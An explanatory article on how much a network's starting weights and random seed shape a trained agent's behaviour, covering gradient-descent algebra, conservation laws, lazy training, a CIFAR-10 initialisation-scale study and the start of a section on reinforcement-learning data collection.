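# How much the starting weights of a trained agent determine its behaviour: initialisation, burn-in and path dependence

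## What starting weights, burn-in and path dependence mean

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a conversation, and receives a number, called the reward, that rates what happened. Most current agents choose their actions with a neural network, a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. The network's output depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little so that the agent receives more reward.

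Each change in training starts from the weights that the last one left, so the first change needs starting weights. These may be random numbers, or they may come from earlier training on something else. Ideally, the finished agent would reflect its task and its reward, and different random starting weights would have produced much the same agent. Sometimes this happens, but in other cases the starting weights still affect the finished agent. That matters to anyone who compares training methods, or who tests one trained agent and hopes the result will hold for the next one.

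### How an agent learns

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each action. Here the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$. It is commonly written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For a walking robot, $s$ might contain the joint angles and speeds, and $a$ might be the force each motor applies.

An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting situation to an end such as a fall or a time limit. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs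 17. Below, an agent's score means its return averaged over many episodes.

Learning runs in a loop:

1. The agent observes the situation, draws an action from its policy and receives a reward and a new situation.
2. It stores this step as a record of four items: situation, action, reward, next situation.
3. After some number of steps, the training algorithm takes a batch of stored records, computes in which direction each weight should move to improve the agent, and moves all of them slightly that way. Then the agent acts again, with the new weights.

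Many algorithms train two kinds of network together, an actor and a critic, so an agent's "starting weights" can mean several sets of numbers. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or action, and the algorithm uses these estimates to judge whether the actor's choices were better or worse than expected. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, trains one actor and two critics. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains the second critic as a guard against overestimated values. Some older methods have no separate actor. In deep Q-learning, a single network estimates the value of every action, and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

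Algorithms also differ in whose experience they can use. An on-policy method learns only from actions that the current policy chose, so it needs fresh data after every round of updates. An off-policy method can learn from actions that any policy chose, including an earlier version of the agent or a human demonstrator. This makes it worthwhile to store old experience in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it at random. Murphy says this helps because each record can be used many times and because a random batch mixes moments that did not follow one another, which makes training more stable. The buffer has a fixed size and drops its oldest records as new ones arrive. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) gives one million steps as a typical size for deep Q-learning. An agent can therefore keep training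 on its earliest actions long after it took them.

### Where random starting weights come from

The simplest choice of starting weights would be to set them all to the same number, say zero. This fails, and the reason takes only a line of algebra. Suppose a network has two hidden units that see the same input $x$, with incoming weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, so that its output is

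$$y = v_1 f(w_1 \cdot x) + v_2 f(w_2 \cdot x).$$

Training moves the weights against the slope of the loss $L$, the quantity it tries to make small. For the incoming weights of unit $j$ that slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\, v_j\, f'(w_j \cdot x)\, x.$$

If $w_1 = w_2$ and $v_1 = v_2$, the expression is the same for both units, and the same holds for the outgoing weights. Both units therefore receive the same update at every step and stay equal, so a layer of a hundred such units could never do more than a single unit does.

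Unequal starting weights break the tie, and random draws are the easy way to get them. The size of the draws matters too. Some units have an S-shaped response that goes flat at both ends; large weights push them onto the flat part, where the slope is close to zero and learning crawls. *Random Initialization*, a lesson from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, therefore multiplies its random draws by 0.01, while warning that other constants can work better. A common recipe, often called Xavier initialisation, sets the range by the size of the layer. In the form that the study notes *Neural Networks Parameter Initialization* give, each weight in a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs comes from a uniform draw between

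$$-\sqrt{\frac{6}{m+n}} \quad \text{and} \quad +\sqrt{\frac{6}{m+n}}.$$

For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the range is roughly $-0.22$ to $0.22$. The formula is a compromise between keeping the signals that pass forward through the layers at a similar strength and doing the same for the corrections that pass back.

The starting weights have to differ from one another, but they don't have to be random. A researcher could draw one good set, save it and use it for every later agent. Hardly anyone does this by hand, but fixing the random seed has the same effect.

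### What a seed fixes, and what it mixes together

A computer's "random" numbers come from a generator that produces a fixed sequence once it has a starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same draws. In ordinary neural-network training, where the dataset exists beforehand, *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists two things that depend on it: the starting weights and the order of the training examples. An agent that gathers its own data brings in more. Nagarajan and colleagues count five common sources of randomness in a training run:

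- the network's starting weights;
- the agent's exploration, since during training it takes some actions at random to find out what they lead to;
- the batches that the algorithm samples from stored experience;
- the environment, which may itself respond at random;
- the arithmetic of graphics processors, many of whose operations give slightly different results from run to run by default.

The seed does not control the last of these, and programmers have to switch it off separately, where the software allows it. Physical robots add sensor delays, as *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out, and no seed controls those either. A single seed often controls everything else. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short function that passes one seed to Python and to NumPy and PyTorch, the two libraries that do the numerical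 work. Changing that seed from 0 to 1 gives the agent new starting weights, but also new exploratory actions, new batches and perhaps a different first situation.

So a result can vary with the seed for reasons other than the starting weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained agents ten times with identical settings and different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and compared the group averages. The averages could differ enough to look like the results of two different algorithms. This is strong evidence that five runs are too few to rank methods, but it doesn't show how much the starting weights mattered, because the runs differed from each other in several ways at once. *Let's Play Again* (2019) notes that either poor starting weights or unlucky random actions early in training can lead an agent into a mediocre strategy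 that it never leaves. Nobody could tell from the final score alone which had happened.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two main sources of variation between agents to nature and nurture. Agents start with different weights and then meet different streams of experience. Two agents can have different experiences even when they share a seed. In the paper's example, two agents whose networks differ slightly in size both train with seed 0 on Puddle World, a small navigation task with a random starting position. The larger network uses more random numbers for its weights, so the two generators are at different points in their sequences when the program draws the starting position. The agents therefore begin in different places and collect very different data. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for agent and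 environment.

Nagarajan and colleagues go further and give each source of randomness its own generator, so they can change the starting weights and hold the rest fixed. Even then, the agents will not encounter the same events. With a fixed exploration seed, both take the same random actions at the same moments, but between those moments they follow different networks. With a fixed batch seed, the algorithm picks records from the same positions in each agent's buffer, but the buffers by then hold different records. Nagarajan and colleagues call this spread of a small early difference the "cascading effect". In such an experiment, the difference in data counts as part of the effect of the starting weights.

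### Burn-in, warm starts, resets and path dependence

The term burn-in came to machine learning from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that explores a probability distribution by a long random walk. Practitioners discard the first stretch of the walk because it still reflects the starting point. Geyer, in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, traces the name to electronics factories, which run new components for a while so that the faulty ones fail before sale.

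For learning agents, "burn-in" more loosely means an initial stretch that is discarded, or that runs under different rules, so that the starting point matters less. In a typical case, an agent only gathers experience at first and begins to update its networks when the buffer holds enough records. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* describes such an exploration phase, and notes that an agent with access to earlier data can fill its buffer with that data and skip the phase. Whether the buffer is filled by exploration or with earlier data, the starting weights are unchanged until the first update.

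A warm start begins training from weights shaped by earlier training, whether on the same task, a related one, or, for language models, a very large body of text. The aim is to keep some of what was learned earlier. Some methods enforce this with a KL penalty, which grows during training as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the starting one. A reset instead discards some or all of the trained weights partway through training and replaces them with random ones.

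Path dependence, the broadest of these terms, means that an agent's final behaviour depends on the course its training took, including its starting weights, as well as on the data and the objective. For an agent that collects its own data, the environment replaces the dataset in this definition, and the experience the agent happens to gather is part of the path. The order of the training tasks is also part of the path, and it might affect the agent's final behaviour even if the random starting weights do not.

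*Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, an essay published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, sketches how path dependence could arise inside a network. Suppose a network might learn either feature A or feature B first. In the simplest case, it eventually learns both, and the order doesn't matter. In a second case, A makes a further feature C easy to learn, B makes D easy to learn, and the network can't have both C and D. Whether A or B came first then determines which one the network learns. In a third case, C or D emerges in the same way and looks stable for most of training, but a more efficient component, E, eventually replaces it. A researcher who stopped training too soon would report strong path dependence, but would find none after a longer run.

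These are thought experiments, and the essay mostly leaves open which of them describes real networks. It says the answer will probably vary with task and architecture. Its definition is useful mainly because it directs attention to how a model generalises beyond its training.

### Weights, score and behaviour elsewhere

"Does the start still show?" is really three questions, and they can have different answers for the same pair of agents.

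Imagine two simulated robots, A and B, that learn to walk on a flat floor. They have the same body, algorithm and reward, which is the distance covered, and differ only in their starting weights. After training, both cover 100 metres per episode, but A takes long upright strides and B shuffles with bent knees. When the floor tilts by ten degrees, which never happened in training, A falls over and B keeps walking.

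Two networks trained from different starting weights will almost certainly differ in nearly every final weight. But swapping two hidden units in robot A's network, along with all their connections, also changes many weights without changing any of the robot's movements. The loss barrier is therefore a more informative measure than a count of differing weights. It is the rise in loss along the straight line between two trained networks' weights, $(1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. A high barrier suggests that training reached two separate solutions, but it doesn't prove this, because swapped units alone can put a high barrier between two networks that behave identically. A careful comparison first reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible.

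The two gaits earn the same return because both cover 100 metres and the reward depends only on distance, not on how the agent moves.

In this example, the difference between the gaits shows in off-distribution behaviour, that is, in situations unlike those of training, where it leads to a fall. Nothing in the training reward favoured one gait over the other on a slope, so the choice between them depended on whatever else differed, which here was the starting weights and everything that followed from them.

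Identical networks give identical policies on any floor, and a reliable gap in score shows that two agents have different policies, and therefore different weights. But agents with equal scores may behave differently elsewhere, and agents with different weights may behave identically. As one commenter on the Alignment Forum essay observed, a single tilted floor is enough to show that two agents differ, whereas showing that they are equivalent would mean comparing them on practically every input they could meet.

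## Why gradient training keeps or erases the starting weights

Robots A and B behaved differently on the slope because training on a flat floor had not determined how they would behave on a slope. Training can also leave some of a model's behaviour undetermined in linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of the starting weights exactly.

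### The part of the start that the data never touch

Suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its only training example has the input $(1,1)$ and the correct output 2, so any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit perfectly. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation, and the example gives no reason to prefer one.

Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small distance against the slope of the loss. Here the loss is $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, and its slope is $2(w_1+w_2-2)$ for both weights. Each step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, so the sum moves towards 2 while the difference $w_1 - w_2$ stays the same. Training ends at $(1,1)$ if it starts from $(0,0)$, and at $(3,-1)$ if it starts from $(4,0)$. Both models fit the training example exactly, but on the new input $(1,0)$ the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.

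Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020), in *Direction Matters*, give the general argument in a few lines. For $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct outputs $y_i$, one step of gradient descent is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_i x_i\,(x_i^\top w_k - y_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Every step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Now split the starting weights $w_0$ into a part that some combination of the training inputs could produce and a remainder, $P_\perp w_0$, at right angles to all of them. No step has any component along the remainder. If training reaches a perfect fit, it ends at

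$$w_\infty = w_* + P_\perp w_0,$$

where $w_*$ is the smallest set of weights that fits the data. In the example $w_*$ is $(1,1)$, and the start at $(4,0)$ leaves a remainder of $(2,-2)$. By Pythagoras's theorem, $w_\infty$ is also the fitting solution nearest to the start. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, state the result in this form: gradient descent from zero finds the smallest solution, and from anywhere else it finds the closest one.

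The argument also covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, because its steps are also sums of multiples of inputs. So in this model, if training reaches a perfect fit, the starting weights affect where it ends but the order of the batches does not.

How much of the starting weights survives depends on the number of independent training examples. A model with 1,000 weights and 100 independent examples has 900 directions in which training cannot change the weights, so a random start keeps about 90% of its squared length. With 1,000 independent examples, nothing survives. The surviving part affects predictions only on inputs that are not linear combinations of the training inputs. Both of the models above predict 4 on $(2,2)$ because it is such a combination.

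In practice there is no sharp line between directions that the data miss and directions that they barely cover. Wu and colleagues use an example with two inputs at right angles, one twice as long as the other, and correct outputs of zero. With a small learning rate, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.9 in the direction of the long input and by 0.975 in the direction of the short one. After 100 steps, the error has shrunk to about 0.003% of its starting value in the long direction, but only to 8% in the short one. A run that stops there keeps some of its starting weights in the short direction, even though the data cover it. They also show that SGD with a larger learning rate can reverse the order, fitting the weakly covered directions first and the strongly covered ones only after the learning rate falls. Both methods have the same end point, but if they stop early they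 keep different parts of the starting weights.

The loss function matters as well. Classifiers commonly use the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident. If a linear rule can separate the two classes, the weights never settle and grow for as long as training continues. A theorem that Bartlett and colleagues report gives their course as

$$\theta_t = \hat\theta \log t + \rho_t,$$

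where $\hat\theta$ is the same for every start and $\rho_t$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights, which in the end is the same from every start. The untouched part is still there at its original size, but the rest outgrows it. This takes a very long time: $\log t$ is 9.2 after ten thousand steps and 18.4 after a hundred million, so ten thousand times as much training only doubles it.

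### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The calculation is easiest in the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, where time $t$ stands for the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w) - \lambda w.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. The slope of the loss, $\nabla L$, has no component along the untouched part, so only the second term acts on it, and

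$$P_\perp w(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\, P_\perp w_0.$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ in the two-weight example. From the start at $(4,0)$, the difference $w_1 - w_2$ falls from 4 to 1.47 at $t=10$ and to 0.04 at $t=46$. The sum settles much faster. By $t=2$ it is within a thousandth of its final value, and the training loss has stopped improving. But the model's prediction on $(1,0)$ is then 2.61, still far from the 0.98 it eventually reaches. A flat training loss is therefore poor evidence that the starting weights no longer affect the model's predictions.

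Decay also makes the fit to the training data slightly worse, since the sum settles at 1.95 instead of 2. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this error, but the untouched part of the starting weights then takes proportionally longer to fade. Bartlett and colleagues note that as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the solution with decay approaches the smallest fitting solution, which is the one training from zero would have reached. This result assumes unlimited training time. In a run of fixed length, the effect of decay on the untouched part depends on the product $\lambda t$ and is negligible when that product is far below 1. Some warm-start methods instead penalise distance from the starting weights, which preserves the untouched part.

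### Quantities that training holds constant

Linear regression has a single layer of weights, but a network's output depends on products of weights from successive layers. Some traces of the starting weights can then survive training, whatever the data are. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, work through the smallest case, a model with two weights $a$ and $b$ that predicts $abx$.

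Let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the product $ab$. Under gradient flow the two weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -g\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -g\,a,$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = -2gab + 2gab = 0.$$

The imbalance $D = a^2 - b^2$ keeps its starting value throughout training. If the product ends at $p$, the final weights satisfy

$$a^2 + b^2 = \sqrt{D^2 + 4p^2}.$$

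Suppose the correct product is 1 and training starts at $(1,6)$, so $D = -35$. Gradient flow ends near $(0.17,\ 5.92)$. From a balanced start such as $(2,2)$, it ends at $(1,1)$.

These two end points have very different weights but identical predictions, since both products equal 1. The start therefore affects the final weights but not the score or the behaviour elsewhere. If training continued on a new target, the start would also affect how quickly the predictions changed. The product changes at the rate $-g(a^2+b^2)$, so for the same error the unbalanced model responds about 17 times as fast.

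The size of the starting weights alone can also affect predictions. Suppose a linear model stores each weight as a square, $\theta_i = u_i^2$, and starts with every $u_i$ equal to a constant $\alpha$. Bartlett and colleagues report that as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, gradient flow tends to the solution with the smallest sum of weights among those that fit the training data, and this solution usually has many zeros. For example, suppose the only training example has input $(1,2)$ and correct output 2. Gradient flow then holds $u_1^2/u_2$ constant at $\alpha$, which together with the condition $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 = 2$ determines the final weights. They end near $(0.01,\ 1.00)$ with $\alpha = 0.01$ and near $(0.78,\ 0.61)$ with $\alpha = 1$. Both solutions fit the training example, but on the new input $(1,0)$ they predict 0.01 and 0.78.

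*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) defines a conservation law as a function of the weights that keeps its starting value under gradient flow for any dataset and any starting weights. This condition is stricter than in linear regression, where the part of the starting weights that survives depends on which examples are missing. In networks with ReLU activation, which passes positive signals and blocks negative ones, each hidden unit has one such law, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte et al., 2023) proved that several types of linear and ReLU network have no independent laws beyond those already known. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) extends the theory to training with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one, and *Transformative or Conservative?*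 (2025) extends it to residual networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

A ReLU layer of 100 units thus has 100 conserved quantities but may have many thousands of weights, so strict conservation laws preserve only a little information about the starting weights. Training on a particular dataset can preserve much more, as it did in the regression example.

Real training does not follow gradient flow exactly, and Das and colleagues calculate how three departures from it affect the imbalance.

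The first is the finite size of the steps. When $a$ and $b$ each move by a step of size $\eta$, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel as before, but a term in $\eta^2$ remains. In the two-weight model, each step multiplies $D$ by $1 - \eta^2 g^2$. Halving the learning rate makes $D$ shrink by a quarter as much per step, but training then needs about twice as many steps, so $D$ shrinks about half as much in total.

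Weight decay directly shrinks the imbalance, giving $D(t) = e^{-2\lambda t}D(0)$. The exponent has a 2 because $D$ contains squares of weights, and weight decay shrinks each weight as $e^{-\lambda t}$.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight by the size of its recent slopes, break the cancellation itself. If the scaling factors for $a$ and $b$ are $p_a$ and $p_b$, one step changes the imbalance by

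$$-2\eta\, g\, ab\,(p_a - p_b)$$

plus terms in $\eta^2$. With a learning rate of 0.001, an effect proportional to $\eta$ can be a thousand times larger than one proportional to $\eta^2$. The formula does not guarantee that the imbalance shrinks, however. Its sign depends on the weights and the slope at that moment.

Das and colleagues started all of these runs at $(1,6)$. Twenty steps of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 left $D$ near $-35$. With a rate of 0.04, $D$ ended near $-3$ because the first steps overshot badly. One step took the product from 6 to $-7.84$, and the large slopes that followed made the $\eta^2$ term large. Adam, using all the data at every step, moved $D$ only to about $-27$. Once the model fits perfectly, its slope is zero, so the weights stop moving and the remaining imbalance stays. When the batches had conflicting targets, so that no single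 batch had zero slope at the solution, both SGD and Adam brought $D$ to about zero within tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. In this model, batch noise removes a trace of the starting weights that training on all the data at every step would have kept.

### Lazy training and feature learning

The regression result has a second use. Over a short enough distance any smooth function is nearly straight, so if training moves a network's weights only slightly, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights:

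$$\bar f(w,x) = f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

Here $f(w_0,x)$ is the untrained network's output on the input $x$, and $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ measures how strongly that output responds to each weight. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when the network stays close to its linear approximation around $w_0$ throughout.

The linearised network is still a complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in $w$. Training it is linear regression with $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ in place of the inputs and $y - f(w_0,x)$ in place of the correct outputs. The starting weights therefore determine both the features, which are the properties of the input that the network can combine, and the random function $f(w_0,x)$ to which training adds a combination of those features.

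One cause of lazy training is a large output scale. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant $\alpha$ means the weights need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to produce the same change in output, and the linear approximation is more accurate over that shorter distance. Chizat and colleagues prove that, when the starting output is zero, the weights move by an amount proportional to $1/\alpha$ over any fixed training time, and the true and linearised paths differ by about $1/\alpha^2$. For many networks, larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger $\alpha$.

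Great width is another cause, because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output. If a layer of $m$ units divides their sum by $\sqrt m$, training becomes lazier as the layer grows, but if it divides by $m$, the weights still move a substantial distance at any width.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described the limit of infinite width. The neural tangent kernel measures how far a training step on one input $x'$ changes the output on another input $x$:

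$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w,x').$$

In a network of ordinary size, this kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width, with their scaling, every random draw gives the same kernel and training leaves it fixed. In this limit, the start no longer affects the features, the first of its two effects, except through the choice of architecture and the variance of the draws.

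The random starting function does not disappear. The trained output depends on it, as *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) also sets out. For a single training example $(x_1, y_1)$ and squared error, the trained output on any input is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{K(x,x_1)}{K(x_1,x_1)}\,\bigl(y_1 - f_0(x_1)\bigr).$$

On the training input this equals $y_1$ whatever $f_0$ was. On an input for which $K(x,x_1)$ is zero, the output is still $f_0(x)$. The two-weight regression is a special case with $K(x,x') = x\cdot x'$. With starting weights $(4,0)$, the untrained model predicts 4 on both $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and the formula gives $4 + \tfrac12(2-4) = 3$ for $(1,0)$, the same value as before.

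This offset is easy to remove. In some experiments, Chizat and colleagues built the network from two identical halves and subtracted one half's output from the other's, so the starting output was zero everywhere. In others, they subtracted the untrained network's output. Either change removes the random starting function, but the features still come from the starting weights.

The alternative to lazy training is feature learning, in which the weights move far enough that $\nabla_w f$ itself changes and the network comes to respond to different properties of its input. Chizat and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of another network with three hidden units. When the starting weights were small, the trained network's units moved until they matched those three, but when the starting weights were large, the units hardly moved and the network still fitted the training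 points. With 100-dimensional inputs, error on new data rose as the starting weights grew.

They then tested wide versions of two common image classifier designs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each design once normally and once with an output scale of ten million, which forces lazy training.

| Network | Standard training, test accuracy | Lazy training, test accuracy |
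|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did worse than older methods that use fixed features, which reach 82% to 84%. Some of the gap comes from poor fitting, since the lazy networks classified only 55% to 61% of their own training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues also mention a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. The result is still good evidence that ordinary, successful image classifiers do not train lazily. The formula for what survives of the starting weights does not hold for those classifiers, so the question has to be answered by experiment.

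### How long image classifiers keep the scale of their starting weights

Das and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this question. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied the size of the random starting weights. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_w/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs to the unit. They tested 25 values of $\sigma_w$ from 0.1 to 2.5, where 1 is an ordinary choice, with five optimisers and five batch sizes. They ran each combination with ten seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks. The learning rate started at 0.001 in every run and fell gradually over 300 epochs, or passes through the data.

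From each run they kept the version with the lowest loss on a validation set and measured its accuracy on test images. They averaged the accuracy over the ten seeds for each value of $\sigma_w$ and calculated the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest averages. A spread of zero would mean that the starting scale had no effect on average accuracy.

With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points. Every scale averaged at least 99.5% on the training images, so the difference was not visible in training accuracy. The spread was 4.3 points under Adam, 4.7 under AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and 4.0 under Muon (a newer optimiser). Adam had no weight decay in this experiment, so decay cannot explain its smaller spread. With batches of 16, the spread was 22.8 points for SGD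 and 1.6 for Adam.

The sizes of the trained weights followed the same pattern. Under SGD, networks that started with larger weights ended with larger weights, while under the adaptive optimisers the weights ended at a similar size regardless of their starting size.

The contrast was still present after all 300 epochs, so the choice of which version to keep does not explain it. At that point, SGD with batches of 128 had a validation accuracy of 85.6% from the smallest starting scale and 61.2% from the largest, while Adam had 88.5% and 86.3%.

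To test whether SGD at such a low learning rate had not finished training, Das and colleagues trained SGD networks for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001. The spread stayed at about 26 points at batch size 128 and was 21.9 points at batch size 16. This control used one seed and five values of $\sigma_w$, but the spread is far larger than the differences between seeds elsewhere in the study, which were mostly around one point for SGD.

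Other settings did remove the dependence. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of strength 0.01 on squared weights, which acts as weight decay in SGD, the spread fell to 0.3 points at both batch sizes. A standard recipe for this kind of network uses a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay, and randomly shifted and mirrored training images. At batch size 128, it gave 94.2% from both $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and $\sigma_w = 2.5$, though Das and colleagues tested it only at those two extremes. At batch size 16, some runs with this recipe nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered.

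On its own, shifting and mirroring the images only reduced SGD's spread from 26.5 to 18.9 points at the low learning rate and batch size 128. A much deeper network, with 56 layers, reached only 61% accuracy on its own training images when it started at the largest scale, so its poor test accuracy reflects a failure to learn as much as a lasting effect of the starting weights.

### Three clocks

Das and colleagues explain these differences by carrying over the three ways of breaking the conservation of $a^2-b^2$. Each gives a sum that grows during training, in effect a clock, and the start fades as the relevant clock advances. With $\eta_k$ for the learning rate at step $k$, $b$ now for the batch size and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay, the clocks are

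$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac1b\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{L_2} = \lambda\sum_k\eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_k\eta_k.$$

The first comes from the $\eta^2$ term and batch noise, which is weaker when batches are larger. The second comes from weight decay, and the third from adaptive optimisers.

The arithmetic is short if one ignores the gradual fall in the learning rate. With 40,000 images and batches of 128, 300 epochs take 93,750 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001,

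$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{93{,}750 \times 0.001^2}{128} \approx 0.0007.$$

Training for 5,000 epochs raises this only to 0.012, which explains why the long run changed so little. Raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies the clock by a hundred. Das and colleagues varied the learning rate and the length of training at batch sizes 16 and 128. For plain SGD without weight decay, the same calculation gives:

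| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | $T_{\text{SGD}}$ | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 469 | 4.5 |

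The clock orders the settings well across both batch sizes, with one small reversal, while the number of epochs clearly does not. The large drop comes once the clock passes 1. The last row is harder to interpret than the others because those networks averaged only 91% accuracy on their training images.

The weight-decay clock passes a similar test. At batch size 128, a learning rate of 0.01 with $\lambda = 0.001$ gives $T_{L_2} = 93{,}750 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.94$, and the spread was 17.4 points. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.005 gives 4.7, and the spread fell to 0.9. In the regression model, the untouched part shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.94}$, to 39%, in the first case and by $e^{-4.7}$, to under 1%, in the second. Swapping the two values in the first case, to a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.01$, again gives 0.94 and a similar spread of 18.5 points. For the standard recipe,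 the clock reads about 3 before counting momentum, which makes the effective steps roughly ten times larger.

For Adam at batch size 128, the third clock reads about 94, more than a hundred thousand times the SGD clock at the same learning rate. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because each clock leaves out an unknown constant, so a reading of 94 on one cannot be compared directly with 4.7 on another. The calculation for adaptive optimisers shows that the imbalance can move quickly, but not that it moves towards zero. Within Adam, the trend does match the clock's prediction. The spread was 1.6 points at batch size 16, where the clock reads 750, and 5.3 points at batch size 256, where it reads 47.

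Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise their results and say that their proofs cover only linear networks. Many entries in their table of learning rates and decay strengths also come from a single seed. Their networks use batch normalisation, which suggests a partly different reading of the main result. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, so if the weights feeding such a layer are 25 times larger, its output is almost the same but the slope of the loss is 25 times smaller. Each SGD step is then 625 times smaller relative to the weights. The starting scale may therefore act largely as a hidden learning-rate setting, which would fit with SGD needing many times more epochs to learn the training images from the largest scale than from the smallest. This affects Adam much less, because Adam rescales its steps. On this reading, the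 start still affects the finished network, but by setting how fast its weights could change rather than through any particular pattern in them.

The experiment also varied only the scale of the starting weights. Two random draws of the same scale can lead to different networks, and averaging over ten seeds hides that difference. Even if a training recipe removed every effect of scale, it might still leave a recognisable trace of the seed, as happens in some language models, or let a tiny change in the weights grow into a large one.

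Finally, the study covers image classifiers and includes no reinforcement learning. Every network trained on the same 40,000 images, whereas an agent's starting policy affects which examples it trains on. None of the three clocks measures this effect.

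## How the starting policy shapes the data it learns from

An agent has to produce its own training examples, whereas an image classifier with poor starting weights can still train on good ones, because people collected and labelled the images beforehand. The agent's starting weights determine its first actions, those actions determine which situations and rewards it records, and the first updates use only those records. The updated policy then collects the next batch. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, call this a coupling between learning and data generation, and point out that an incompetent agent generates little relevant training data.

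A chance preference in the starting weights can grow or fade during training. It can grow because the agent gathers more evidence about the actions it already favours. Small models that we can solve by hand show when each happens.

### Starting values fade only through use

Suppose an agent has no neural network, only a table with one estimated value $Q$ for each action. After an action pays a reward $r$, the agent moves that action's estimate part of the way towards it:

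$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant step size. If the action always pays $r$, its estimate after $n$ tries is

$$Q_n = r + (1-\alpha)^n\,(Q_0 - r).$$

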